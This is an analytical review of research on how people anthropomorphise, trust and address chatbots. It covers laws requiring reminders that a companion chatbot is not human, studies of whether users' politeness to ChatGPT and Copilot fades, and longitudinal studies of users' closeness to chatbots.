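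In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) told 115 people, most of them young, that they would be talking to an AI chatbot. Each person had 18 short interactions with Google's Gemini 2.0. For half the participants, the researchers had separately set the model's warmth and competence by instructing it to show a minimal, medium or maximal amount of each. The other half talked to versions that differed in empathy.

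Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised ratings of the chatbot's human-likeness by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, while competence had no significant effect on them. Trust depended mainly on competence, which raised it by 2.3 points, compared with 0.6 for warmth. A chatbot's tone can therefore make it seem more human to people who know it is a chatbot, without making them trust it much more. But participants who gave high ratings for human-likeness may just have been describing the chatbot's style, so the ratings don't show that they believed it had feelings.

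Evidence is mixed on whether humanlike cues make people confide more in chatbots. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a four-week experiment, found that an AI designed to seek a relationship made people more comfortable sharing personal information, though they were already fairly comfortable with the other versions. Comfort with sharing averaged 68 across the experiment, against 42 to 50 for the other measures of attachment. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, a review of chatbots and mental health, notes that humanlike features in counselling chatbots sometimes make people confide less. One possible explanation is that some users talk freely because no person is listening, and a humanlike manner makes them feel that one is.

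### Understanding how a chatbot works

A label doesn't explain why a chatbot writes "that sounds exhausting". *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, a review of chatbots that encourage exercise, suggests that people fall back on human explanations because they can't see how the model works and because such explanations are more reassuring than abstract computation. On this view, users who had a better explanation would need the human one less. This is close to Weizenbaum's claim and to the part of Epley's three-factor theory about the wish to understand and predict.

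Evidence about people who already know more about technology is inconsistent. Luger and Sellen's more technical users tended to call Siri "it", but many of the Stanford team's polite participants wrote programs. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, people who enjoy engaging with technical systems saw more empathy in the advice. In the second, they rated its quality higher but didn't see more empathy. People can enjoy technology or write programs for years without learning how a language model composes a sentence, and these studies don't show what would happen if an ordinary user learned this.

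An experiment on AI literacy could give half of a group of users a lesson on how a language model builds a reply piece by piece from probabilities, and the other half an equally long lesson on, say, the history of chatbots. The experimenters would need to compare users' messages before and after the lesson as well as ask them whether chatbots have feelings, because people who took the first lesson can guess which answer the teacher wants. If the lesson changed people's answers but they kept typing "thanks, that helped", it would have changed their stated beliefs but not their social response to the chatbot.

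A lesson might explain how a chatbot works ("it predicts text") and also tell users what to conclude from that ("it doesn't care about you"). If users then change their minds, researchers can't tell whether they did so because they understood the mechanism or because they took the teacher's word for the conclusion.

### Do people who use chatbots more see less in them?

Colombatto and Fleming (2024) found that the more people used ChatGPT, the more capacity for experience, such as having feelings, they attributed to it. The recalibration account predicts the opposite. On that account, using chatbots should gradually do what such a lesson is meant to do in an hour, so the people who use them most should be the least inclined to see a mind in them.

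This is some evidence against the account, but it doesn't refute it, because the survey compared different people at one time. Suppose, with invented figures, that enthusiasts start by rating ChatGPT's capacity for experience at 60 out of 100 and sceptics at 20. Over a year of use, everyone's rating falls by 10 points. The enthusiasts become heavy users, while the sceptics open the chatbot once a month. A survey at the end of the year would find average ratings of 50 among heavy users and 10 among light users, so use would appear to raise ratings even though everyone's had fallen.

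The enthusiasts in this example use the chatbot more because of what they believe about it. A third factor, such as loneliness or a generally favourable view of AI, could also raise both use and belief. In both experiments by Festor and colleagues, people with more positive attitudes to AI perceived more empathy in the advice, and such people presumably use chatbots more. What people talk about may matter too. In the study by Kadambi and colleagues, personal topics such as relationships strengthened the effects of warmth and empathy on how human the chatbot seemed, so someone who talks to a chatbot about their marriage every day has different grounds for an opinion of it than someone who uses it every day for spreadsheets.

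Frequency of use is a poor measure of experience. Someone who started using ChatGPT last month may use it every hour, but someone who has used it weekly for three years has had much longer to notice its stock phrases.

Still, the correlation could arise because using a chatbot changes what people believe about it. After a hundred perceptive answers, a user may reasonably find it more plausible that the chatbot has some kind of inner life. To test this, researchers would have to ask the same people before and after they start using a chatbot, and preferably decide at random who uses it a lot.

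### The laws on reminders

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companion chatbots, meaning any system that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over repeated conversations. In *Adam's Law*, a law firm's analysis, Eichen and Leong (2026) think this probably includes some general-purpose chatbots.

SB 243, as passed by the California Legislature, has separate rules for disclosing that a chatbot is not human and for reminding users of it. The operator must give clear notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. An adult who opens an app called an AI companion may therefore get no notice. For users the operator knows to be minors, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22602* also requires a message at least every three hours of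 continuing interaction, reminding them to take a break and that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human".

That rule for minors will not last long. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) lists its author as Senator Stephen Padilla, who also introduced SB 243. Eichen and Leong explain that the new law repeals SB 243's provisions for minors, including the three-hour reminder, and replaces them with a much larger set of duties, most of which begin on 1 July 2027. Companies that admit children will have to assess the risks before releasing a chatbot and, by default, switch off its memory of past conversations and its push notifications. Lecher reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) that the wider package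 of bills signed that day also limits chatbot sessions. Measures like these change the product, so they can work even if a child ignores every message about what a chatbot is.

New York's law applies to adults as well. Higley (2026) reports in *Ask the expert* that companion platforms there must tell users at least every three hours that no human is on the other end and that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". This goes further than California's wording. A user who accepts that a chatbot isn't human may well dispute the claim about emotion, and could then dismiss the whole message.

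The interval between reminders may matter more than their wording. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for forty minutes every night could easily grow attached to it, but might never see a reminder that appears every three hours, depending on how the company counts a continuing conversation.

### Whether reminders help

Supporters of frequent reminders think that a single notice wears off. A 2025 opinion piece in Undark argues that in emotionally sensitive conversations, chatbots should often remind users that they are talking to an AI and that it has clear limits. The mindlessness explanation offers some support for this, since reminding people of the machine should interrupt a thoughtless habit. Lee's experiment with the flattering computer also offers some support, since a second task made people forget their suspicion. The labels used by Festor and colleagues had a reliable effect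 only when they appeared on every page, but those readers, unlike chatbot users, had no other way of knowing who wrote the advice.

In *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued against mandatory reminders that a chatbot isn't human. According to UW-Milwaukee's summary, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argued that people who form relationships with chatbots already know this and become strongly attached anyway. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) likewise found users who knew their conversations were artificial but still found them emotionally significant.

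This is a strong objection to notices that only state the fact. It is a weaker objection to reminders, because it shows that people can know something and still become attached, not that reminding them has no effect. Smokers know that smoking is dangerous, but it is still an open question whether seeing a given warning at the right moment makes them smoke less.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that reminders could strengthen attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them or gossip about them at school, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. A reminder that the chatbot isn't human could therefore reassure them that it is safe to say more. In her interview with Higley, Campos-Castillo added that this would also put users' privacy at greater risk, because companion platforms aren't bound by the confidentiality rules that protect what people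 tell a therapist.

The experiment by Kleinert and colleagues gives this prediction little support. People who thought their partner was an AI wrote less and felt less close to it, and their messages were no more personal. But they had no prior relationship with the partner and no secret they needed to tell it. A teenager who has confided in the same companion chatbot for months might well react differently.

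Their most serious concern is that reminders could hurt isolated people. Some users take comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it isn't a person, which researchers have called a bittersweet paradox. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companionship, felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seemed to be no one else. For someone like that, a reminder every three hours could make them more aware of the loneliness that led them to the chatbot. Higley also reports Campos-Castillo's fear that reminders might increase the risk of suicidal thoughts in some vulnerable users. That fear is based on individual cases, in which it's hard to separate the chatbot's effect from earlier distress.

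Chatbots may serve such users poorly even without reminders. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from AI companions. A reminder that makes such a person sad for an evening may be worth it if it leads them to ring a friend, but probably isn't if they have no friend to ring.

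Campos-Castillo told Higley there was no clear evidence that reminders stop people from becoming attached, but her own warnings also rest on indirect evidence. She and Laestadius don't want to abolish reminders. They want research on when to send them and when to hold them back, and UW-Milwaukee reports that they think a reminder is probably less harmful in a conversation that isn't emotionally intense. Sending reminders only in those conversations would leave out the emotionally intense moments, when they are most needed according to Undark's opinion piece.

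A direct test would randomly assign users of a companion chatbot to see one of several messages, then measure their mood, how much they confide and how long they stay over several weeks. One group should see only "take a break" and another only "this is not a human". California's message for minors combines the two, so if children logged off sooner after seeing it, nobody could tell which part had caused them to. The test would also have to include lonely and distressed people, with careful supervision. Kleinert and colleagues screened out anyone with mental health problems, which was sensible for their purposes but excluded many of the people for whom the reminders are meant.

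## Whether manners fade with experience

People wrote less politely to ChatGPT in 2025 than in 2023, at least in the conversations they chose to make public. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, found a "please", a "could you" or some other courtesy in 16.2% of the requests and questions they sampled from 2023, and 10.9% of those from 2025. The drop fits the common account that manners fade with experience, but ChatGPT also gained many users between those years, so the average could have fallen without anyone changing their manners. Researchers who followed the same users over time found much steadier habits.

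### ChatGPT prompts in 2023 and 2025

The linguists Šekrst and Karlić had noticed their own prompts growing "terse and imperative, even a little draconian". To see whether other people's prompts had changed too, they sampled 1,000 English prompts per year from ShareChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They counted any single user message as a prompt, and more than half of the sample came from later in a conversation.

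ChatGPT lets users create a public link to a conversation. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected conversations by searching the Internet Archive for these links. Most people presumably decided to share a conversation only after having it, so they were not writing for researchers. But they probably shared conversations that had gone well or were funny, and nobody knows whether people are as polite in those as in the ones they keep private.

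Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the prompts, GPT 5.5 made a second pass, and Šekrst and Karlić then checked the labels. The labels separated phatic messages from directives, which ask for information or a piece of work. A directive counted as polite if it contained anything from a list that included "please", "could you", "hello" and "good job".

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Phatic messages, out of 1,000 prompts | 23 (2.3%) | 16 (1.6%) |
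| Directives with a politeness marker | 158 of 977 (16.2%) | 107 of 984 (10.9%) |
| Questions that request a task ("Can you translate this song?") | 83 (8.5%) | 51 (5.2%) |
| Sentence fragments ("translate song") | 42 (4.3%) | 89 (9.0%) |
| Pasted material with no instruction | 38 (3.9%) | 75 (7.6%) |

The percentages in the last three rows are shares of all directives. If politeness had not changed, a gap as large as the one in the second row would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand pairs of samples. The fall in phatic messages, from 23 to 16, could easily be due to chance.

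Some of the lost politeness may be only a change in how people phrase requests. There were 32 fewer questions that request a task, and if all the missing questions had contained "could you" or "would you", they would account for 32 of the 51 polite directives that disappeared. Many people write "could you" without intending it as politeness, so losing that phrase is weaker evidence of fading manners than losing "thank you" would be. Šekrst and Karlić counted all the markers together, so their count doesn't show how much each one fell.

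### Why the prompts got shorter

Šekrst and Karlić think the main cause is that users have learned how much ChatGPT can infer. Among prompts that asked for a task, the share that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%, the largest change they found. A user who would have typed "translate this to English" in 2023 could type "to English" in 2025 and get the same result. If they are right, users mostly dropped courtesies along with other words they no longer needed.

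They also conclude that people come to treat ChatGPT more as an instrument and less as a social partner. This is closer to the common account, but it doesn't follow from the first explanation. A surgeon can say "scalpel" to a nurse without treating the nurse as a tool. People use fragments with those they trust to understand, so shorter prompts could even mean that users now think more highly of ChatGPT.

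A rough check using the published counts shows that the growth of fragments and pasted text explains only a small part of the decline in politeness. Without pasted material, which has no room for a "please", the share of polite prompts fell from 16.8% in 2023 to 11.8% in 2025. Without fragments as well, and assuming that none of them were polite, it fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. That is a drop of about a quarter in written-out prompts, compared with a third overall.

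Users who stop saying "please" may simply have found that it made no difference to the answer, so the change doesn't show that they stopped seeing a person. Šekrst and Karlić point out that a chatbot has no "face", the term in politeness theory for the public self-image that a blunt request can threaten. They argue that politeness therefore serves no purpose in a prompt, except as a habit users carry over. But the participants at Stanford in the 1990s were polite to a computer even though they knew it had no face either.

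### Splitting the average

Suppose that some of the prompts from 2025 came from early users, who were already using ChatGPT in 2023, and the rest from newcomers. The average politeness rate is each group's share of the prompts multiplied by that group's rate, added together:

average = (early users' share × their rate) + (newcomers' share × their rate)

The change in the average since 2023 then has three parts:

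1. the early users' share × the change in their rate since 2023
2. the newcomers' share × the change in their rate since they joined
3. the newcomers' share × the gap between the rate at which they started and the average in 2023

The first two parts are within-user change, and the third is a composition effect. In the simplest case of a composition effect, the early users write 30% of the prompts in 2025 and are still polite in 16.2% of them. Newcomers write the other 70% and have been polite in 8.6% of their prompts since they joined. The average is then 0.3 × 16.2 + 0.7 × 8.6, or 10.9%, the figure Šekrst and Karlić found, even though no user has become less polite.

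Other histories lead to the same average. All the figures below, apart from the averages, are invented.

| | Early users, 2023 | Early users, 2025 | Newcomers on joining | Newcomers, 2025 | Average, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 16.2% | 16.2% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 10.9% |
| Everyone becomes less polite | 16.2% | 10.9% | 16.2% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Early users become more polite | 16.2% | 20.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 10.9% |

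The common account is irrelevant to the first row, right about the second and wrong about the third. Two samples of prompts aren't enough to show which of these histories occurred.

ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and, according to Yan and colleagues, had more than 700 million weekly users by mid-2025, so newcomers may well have written over 70% of the later prompts. If they did, and if they were as polite as people had been in 2023, the early users would need a politeness rate below zero to bring the average down to 10.9%. So if newcomers did write that share, at least part of the decline must come from them, either because they were less polite when they arrived or because they became so afterwards.

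The split above leaves out people who stopped using ChatGPT. If polite users were more likely to leave, the politeness rate among the remaining early users would fall even if none of them changed, which would be another composition effect. The same would happen if curt users started writing more prompts, because the rate is a share of prompts, not of people.

The mix of messages can also change. Šekrst and Karlić's 2025 sample contains slightly more messages from the middle of conversations, which name the requested action less often than opening messages do. This explains very little of the shift toward unnamed actions, although they suggest it contributed. On its own, the change in mix would have lowered the share of task requests that named the action from 62.9% to 62.3%, but the share actually fell to 48.0%. They didn't publish separate politeness rates for opening and later messages,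 but such a small change in the mix couldn't explain much of the fall in politeness either.

Šekrst and Karlić acknowledge that they can't tell whether individual users changed or the mix of users did. Nobody else can tell from these data either, because ShareChat doesn't record which ChatGPT conversations came from the same person. In their preliminary look at prompts from a Reddit forum where people exchange tips on prompting, the trends went in the opposite direction. The average could therefore change just because the share of such hobbyists among users did.

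Adding a second collection wouldn't solve the problem. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which uses both ShareChat and WildChat, warns that comparing them mixes together differences in how researchers collected the conversations, where users lived and which models they used.

### Six months with Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to the company's search engine, between April and September 2024. They could follow individuals because Copilot identifies returning users by their logins and cookies. To include enough heavy users, they sampled about 250 people who were active on one day, about 250 who were active on two, and so on up to fifty or more. They excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the first three months of the year, so most of the people they studied were probably new to it. They also sampled about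 1,000 conversations at random from each day to see how the whole population was changing.

Individuals changed very little between the first and last quarters of their active days. Their sentences became 6% to 10% longer, for example, while changes in the whole population were about three times as large. The number of messages per conversation rose across the population but fell among people who were active on 11 to 25 days. Someone who saw only the population figures might wrongly conclude that users were learning to have longer conversations.

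The difference came from newcomers. Hicke and Tomlinson grouped people who had used Copilot on no more than four days by when they first appeared. Those who arrived later already behaved in the way that the population as a whole was coming to behave. From their earliest conversations, heavy users also wrote more complex messages and brought more professional tasks than light users did.

Online forums offer an older parallel. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of research on language in society, describes two communities of beer reviewers whose members first adopted the community's language and then stopped adapting, even though that language kept changing. Newcomers must have brought in much of the later change. Chatbot users have even less reason to keep up with one another, because they can't see how other people write to the chatbot.

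Hicke and Tomlinson didn't measure politeness. Their closest category was small talk, which covers jokes, casual chat and questions about the chatbot itself. It was rare from the start, at 2.4% of conversations among people active on ten days or fewer, and it declined slightly over time among the most active users. Those users also spent less time on what the researchers call open-ended discovery, which includes chatting with Copilot out of curiosity or boredom. This may be a small novelty effect, like Siri's owners asking it for jokes in the early weeks, but people can stop joking with a chatbot and still say "please" to it.

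The study is less conclusive than it sounds for two other reasons. First, it compares averages, so changes in opposite directions would cancel out. Hicke and Tomlinson describe habits as "sticky", but they acknowledge that different people may have changed in different directions. Second, people who were new to Copilot in April 2024 weren't necessarily new to chatbots. ChatGPT had been available for well over a year, so some of them may already have become less polite while using it.

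### Who keeps typing "please"

The evidence about individual courtesy comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users shared in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. *Show or Tell?* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) takes opening messages from it and separates how people ask from what they ask for. In "Hi, can you translate this letter?", the task is to translate the letter, and "Hi, can you" is the wording around it. Any manners a user shows are mostly in that wording.

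In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, the same three researchers then counted particular words in the conversations of about 1,900 long-term users, who had each started at least ten conversations over at least 15 days. They checked whether a person had used a word in their first five conversations, then how often it appeared in that person's later ones.

| Word or phrase | People who used it in their first five conversations | Later conversations in which they used it | Later conversations in which everyone else used it |
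|---|---|---|---|
| "please" | 318 | 29% | 2.5% |
| "can you" | 275 | 23% | 2.0% |
| "hi" | 63 | 21% | 0.4% |
| "thank" | 25 | 4.1% | 0.2% |

The sixth of users who said "please" early on were more than eleven times as likely as others to say it later. Assuming everyone had the same number of later conversations, this group typed about 70% of the later "pleases". Everyone's writing repeats itself to some extent, so the researchers ran the same comparison for the letter "b". People who had used it early were only about twice as likely as others to use it later.

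These data contain only the first message of each conversation, and only if it made a request, so they leave out a bare "hello" and any thanks at the end. Opening messages are still well suited to testing whether manners fade over months, because politeness can wear off during a conversation, as it did in the experiment that Mehta and colleagues summarise, and return at the start of the next.

The table shows that people differ and that the differences last, but it doesn't show whether the polite users became less polite. Early users of "please" were those who typed it in at least one of their first five conversations, so their early rate was at least 20%. We would need the exact rate to compare it with the later 29%. Even then, the early rate would look unusually high because these people were selected for saying "please" in those conversations.

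### From one conversation to a hundred

The three researchers also fitted a model to estimate how the odds of using a word (the chance of using it divided by the chance of not using it) change with each further conversation. The model allows for some people using a word more than others. In the model, each new conversation multiplies the odds by the same factor, which is e^*b* if the coefficient is *b*. Over 100 conversations, the factor is e^(100*b*).

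The coefficient for "hi" is −0.0058, so the odds of a greeting fall by 44% over 100 conversations (e^(−0.58) = 0.56). The last column below shows what this would mean for a person who starts at the rate in the previous table.

| Word or phrase | Coefficient per conversation | Change in the odds over 100 conversations | Change in one person's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "please" | +0.00062 | up 6% | from 29% to 30% |
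| "can you" | −0.0020 | down 18% | from 23% to 20% |
| "hi" | −0.0058 | down 44% | from 21% to 13% |
| "thank" | −0.0058 | down 44%, but not statistically significant | from 4.1% to 2.3% |

On these estimates, people greet chatbots less as they gain experience but keep saying "please". They may come to feel that there is nobody to greet, or that a greeting is unnecessary when the same chatbot is always available, just as people who share an office don't say hello before every question. "Please" may have become a fixed part of how they write requests to a chatbot, since a script for talking to machines can include that sort of politeness.

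The figures for 100 conversations are an extrapolation, because half of the long-term users had about 14 or fewer. Over 14 conversations, the odds of "hi" fall by only 8% and the odds of "please" rise by less than 1%.

A constant factor also can't describe a sharp early drop followed by a long flat stretch, which is the more likely pattern because people settle on their phrasing so early. The researchers print the record of one user who had seven conversations. The first, a request for a Python program, began with "Please", and the second also began with "please". The third, for an email template, began with "i need". From the fourth on, the user typed only bare requests, for song lyrics, a story and a summary, often adding "simple words only" and a word limit.

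That user did what the common account predicts, and quickly. If many people did the same, a model of gradual change could still show "please" holding steady afterwards. But the user's tasks changed at the same time, and one record can't show how common this is. Counting "please" in each of the first three conversations of everyone who went on to have at least ten would show that.

### Habit or personality

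People may keep saying "please" to a chatbot because they happened to start that way, or because they say "please" to everyone. The three researchers favour the first explanation, which they call priming. In their model, early use of "please" multiplied the odds of later use by 79, even after they allowed for differences between users.

The model can't rule out personality as an explanation. Each user either said "please" in the first five conversations or didn't, so no user can be observed both with and without the early "please". A generally polite person will tend to say it both early and later. The researchers say their data can't support causal claims. An experiment could test priming by showing new users example prompts, some with "please" and some without, and seeing whether any difference in the users' own prompts lasted.

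A person's manners in their first few conversations are a good guide to their manners later, and newcomers with different manners would change the average across users.

Zhu and colleagues found a clearer change in how much people explain. In their first conversation, long-term users mostly typed one or two bare requests. By the twentieth, they more often included background material, such as the text they wanted the chatbot to work on. Šekrst and Karlić, by contrast, found that the population they studied was leaving more unsaid. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, since a person can paste a whole essay and not say what to do with it. But the population's trend toward shorter requests shouldn't be taken to show how a typical user changes.

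### Experience, dates and tasks

Even if the same people were less polite to a chatbot in 2025 than in 2023, experience may not be the reason. The chatbot had also improved by then, and they had read two years of news about it. Šekrst and Karlić recount that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said users' polite messages cost the company tens of millions of dollars a year, though he called it "money well spent". Even someone who had started using the chatbot a week earlier could have stopped typing "thanks" after reading that.

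Researchers can try to remove such influences by comparing new and long-time users on the same day. But these users joined at different times, and Hicke and Tomlinson found that people who join at different times can differ from the start. The time since a person joined is the current date minus the date they joined, so no analysis of ordinary logs can fully separate the effects of all three without making an assumption about at least one.

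A company could avoid this problem with a waiting list. If it chose at random who got access first and who waited six months, the two groups would be similar. It could compare them on the day the second group joined, when everyone had the same chatbot and had seen the same news. Any difference in manners would come from using the chatbot, provided the second group hadn't used a rival product while waiting.

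A change of task can also look like a change of manners. The three researchers sorted conversations into six kinds of task and compared each person's wording for one kind with their wording for everything else. Requests for social and emotional support differed most from the person's usual wording, nearly twice as much as a random selection of the same person's conversations did. Somebody who talks to a chatbot about a break-up in March and about invoices in September may seem to have become colder toward it, but might write just as warmly as before if they talked about the break-up again.

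### Weaknesses of the WildChat evidence

WildChat doesn't identify its users, so researchers treat all conversations from one internet address, stored in scrambled form, as coming from one person. If a polite person and a curt one share a connection, they may look like a single user whose manners change. If a person's address changes, they are counted as a new user even though their habits are already fixed. That would make beginners' habits look more settled than they are and could hide a real change in the first few conversations.

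WildChat's users are also unusual. They reached the chatbot through Hugging Face, a platform mainly for people who work with AI models, so many probably already knew about language models. Hicke and Tomlinson found that even WildChat's occasional users made many programming and creative writing requests. The requests of WildChat's users most resembled those of Copilot's most active users. People with that background may have little to learn about what a chatbot is, which leaves less room for the change the common account describes.

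In the full WildChat collection, 39% of the conversations begin with a long block of text that at least a hundred others share, which suggests that a program sent them or that people pasted in a template. One template, which asks for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, appears 145,547 times. Most of the other common templates date from after August 2024, later than the conversations that Zhu and colleagues used. Zhu and colleagues also removed runs of nearly identical messages. Still, repeatedly pasting the same polite template could make a user's manners look steadier than they are.

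Finally, the people who keep using a chatbot differ from those who leave. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, users who varied their wording more in the first few conversations went on using the chatbot for longer, perhaps because they enjoyed it more or had more kinds of work for it. Long-term users also don't include people who left early, for example because a chatbot's stock phrases put them off.

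The Copilot study has fewer of these problems, because it identifies people better and includes light users, but it lacks the measurement that matters most here. Despite their different weaknesses, both studies found that individuals changed little. Together they make it unlikely that many individuals were steadily dropping "please" in 2023 and 2024. They don't rule out a quick drop in the first few conversations, and they provide little evidence about people who have used chatbots for three years.

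### When users switched to GPT-4

Switching to a new model can change how people word their prompts, even after their wording has settled. WildChat at first offered only GPT-3.5, and added GPT-4 about six months later, in October 2023. The three researchers found 246 people who had more than three conversations with each model. They measured how much each person's wording varied among their last few conversations with GPT-3.5, and how much it differed between those conversations and their first few with GPT-4. The difference between the models was significantly larger than the variation within GPT-3.5, and about as large as the differences among a typical beginner's prompts.

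They interpret this as a return to exploring. If novelty drives social responses, experienced users should also start greeting the chatbot again for a while at this point. But the comparison only shows that people wrote differently to GPT-4, not that they tried many ways of writing to it. Switching from one fixed routine to another would produce the same result. People may also have saved their harder tasks for the better model, and wording depends on the task.

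The change in wording doesn't show whether the 246 users became warmer or more businesslike, or kept the same manners and started writing longer instructions. The conversations are public, so researchers could count how often these people typed "hi" and "please" just before the switch, just after it and ten conversations later. A rise that soon disappeared would suggest a novelty effect, while a steady count would suggest that people had kept their old manners.

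## Whether closeness falls or grows over weeks

To learn whether people feel closer to a chatbot over time, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions repeatedly over days or weeks, because logs show only behavior, such as whether people keep typing "please". In the best-known study of this kind from before language models, people came to feel less close to the chatbot, as the common account predicts. Studies of language models have since found rises in closeness, falls, and a dip followed by a recovery.

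### Three weeks with Mitsuku

Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis of Tilburg University published the older study in 2021. They asked 118 people, mostly students, to get to know Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won the Loebner Prize for social chatbots four times. Participants had seven five-minute conversations with it over three weeks and filled in a questionnaire after each one. Their social attraction to Mitsuku, roughly how much they would like it as a friend, fell over time. They also reported telling it less about themselves as the study went on, and by the end they didn't regard it as a friend.

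In *Interview on chatbots* (van Zundert, 2019), the researchers Croes and Antheunis recalled that participants found the chatbot Mitsuku funny in their first conversation and were impressed by what it knew. Later, it began to repeat itself, barely remembered earlier chats, and gave some replies that were incomprehensible or even inappropriate. Croes and Antheunis thought that novelty had raised the first ratings, and that Mitsuku then became predictable and less enjoyable. They also thought it hindered friendship by repeatedly reminding people that it was a robot.

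This is a real within-user change, and it closely fits the common account, since people noticed the machine's habits and cooled toward it. But people would probably also lose affection for a human acquaintance who repeated themselves and forgot every earlier conversation. Participants may have cooled because Mitsuku was poor company, not because they had learned something about machines. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the decline could come from participants tiring of the task.

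### Language models over days and weeks

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, found by contrast that closeness rose over five days. Their 992 participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a language model for advice about their relationships with other people, on a set topic each day. Ratings of closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 points between the first conversation and the fifth. Ratings of its competence rose by almost as much. Participants described their conversations as increasingly intimate, and their messages also contained more personal information as the week went on.

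Participants' ratings of how appropriate the replies were stayed level, so they weren't just rating everything higher. But every group talked to an AI, so the study can't show how much of the rise would have occurred with another daily task. If the later topics invited more personal answers than the earlier ones, that would also have contributed to the rise. And the study lasted only five days, which could all have fallen within the period when a chatbot still feels new.

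Conversations a week apart gave less consistent results. For *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 110 people who already used the AI companion services Replika or Character.AI. Once a week for four weeks, participants talked to "Study Bot", a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that had access to their earlier conversations with it. They rated it on the same 22 measures they had already used to rate their own companions. The table shows how many points lower Study Bot scored than those companions on seven-point scales.

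| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Feeling of connection | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Depth of what people confided | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

In the first week, participants found Study Bot nearly as humanlike as the companions they had chosen. The gap then widened significantly on 16 of the 22 measures. This looks like a novelty effect wearing off, though the ratings later recovered, whereas Mitsuku's kept falling. Over the four weeks, 20 of the measures showed no significant steady trend. One of the two exceptions was the depth of people's disclosures to Study Bot, which increased.

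Hwang and colleagues extended these curves and predicted that after a few more conversations, participants would respond to Study Bot just as they did to their own companions. Four points are too few to support that prediction. A U-shaped curve keeps rising after it turns, so the same method would soon put Study Bot far above companions that people had been using for over a month.

Participants who thought highly of their own companion also tended to think highly of Study Bot. They may have brought habits from one chatbot to the other, as the theory of human-machine scripts predicts when an experienced user meets an unfamiliar machine. But some people give generous ratings to everything, which would produce the same correlation.

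Two smaller studies found growth over longer periods. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues. In that study, 89 people used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot for emotional and social conversations for at least ten minutes a day, while another 60 used AI and the internet as they normally would. The first group became more attached to their chatbot but not more dependent on it. For *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships*, Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 25 Replika users over twelve weeks in the early 2020s. Relationships formed gradually, much as they do between people, but participants differed widely in when they began to confide in Replika and what happened afterwards.

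Two larger trials provide only limited evidence on this question. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle, and 155 finished. On days 7, 14 and 21, participants rated whether Replika could feel pain, remember things or be conscious, and how humanlike it seemed. Guingrich and Graziano used these scores to find out who anthropomorphises more, but did not report whether the average score rose or fell. The comparison group answered the same questions about the word games, and some of them attributed mental states to the games, so a middling score on such a questionnaire may not reflect a considered belief.

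Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some typed and others used one of two voices, and the topics were personal, impersonal or free. The researchers asked how much people trusted the chatbot and saw it as a friend only at the end, so these answers can't show change. They also recorded how long people talked, which averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely over the minimum, and hardly changed in four weeks. Time spent might not reflect growing closeness here, because participants were paid to talk for five minutes and had an obvious reason to stop then.

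### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

Over several weeks, people can come to enjoy a chatbot less and still be sorrier to lose it. Hannah Rose Kirk and her colleagues looked for this pattern among 2,028 British adults in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Participants talked to Meta's language model Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

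The researchers made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm, by adjusting its internal calculations. This kept its manner fixed even if a user asked it to behave differently. Warm versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the relationship. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the versions, to conversations about either emotional matters or British politics, and to a model that either could or could not draw on earlier conversations.

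After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Between the first and last sessions, ratings of the warm versions fell by 3.2 points (0.17 per session) and ratings of the cold ones rose by 3.6 (0.19 per session). The average across both groups therefore hardly moved, although people in each had recalibrated.

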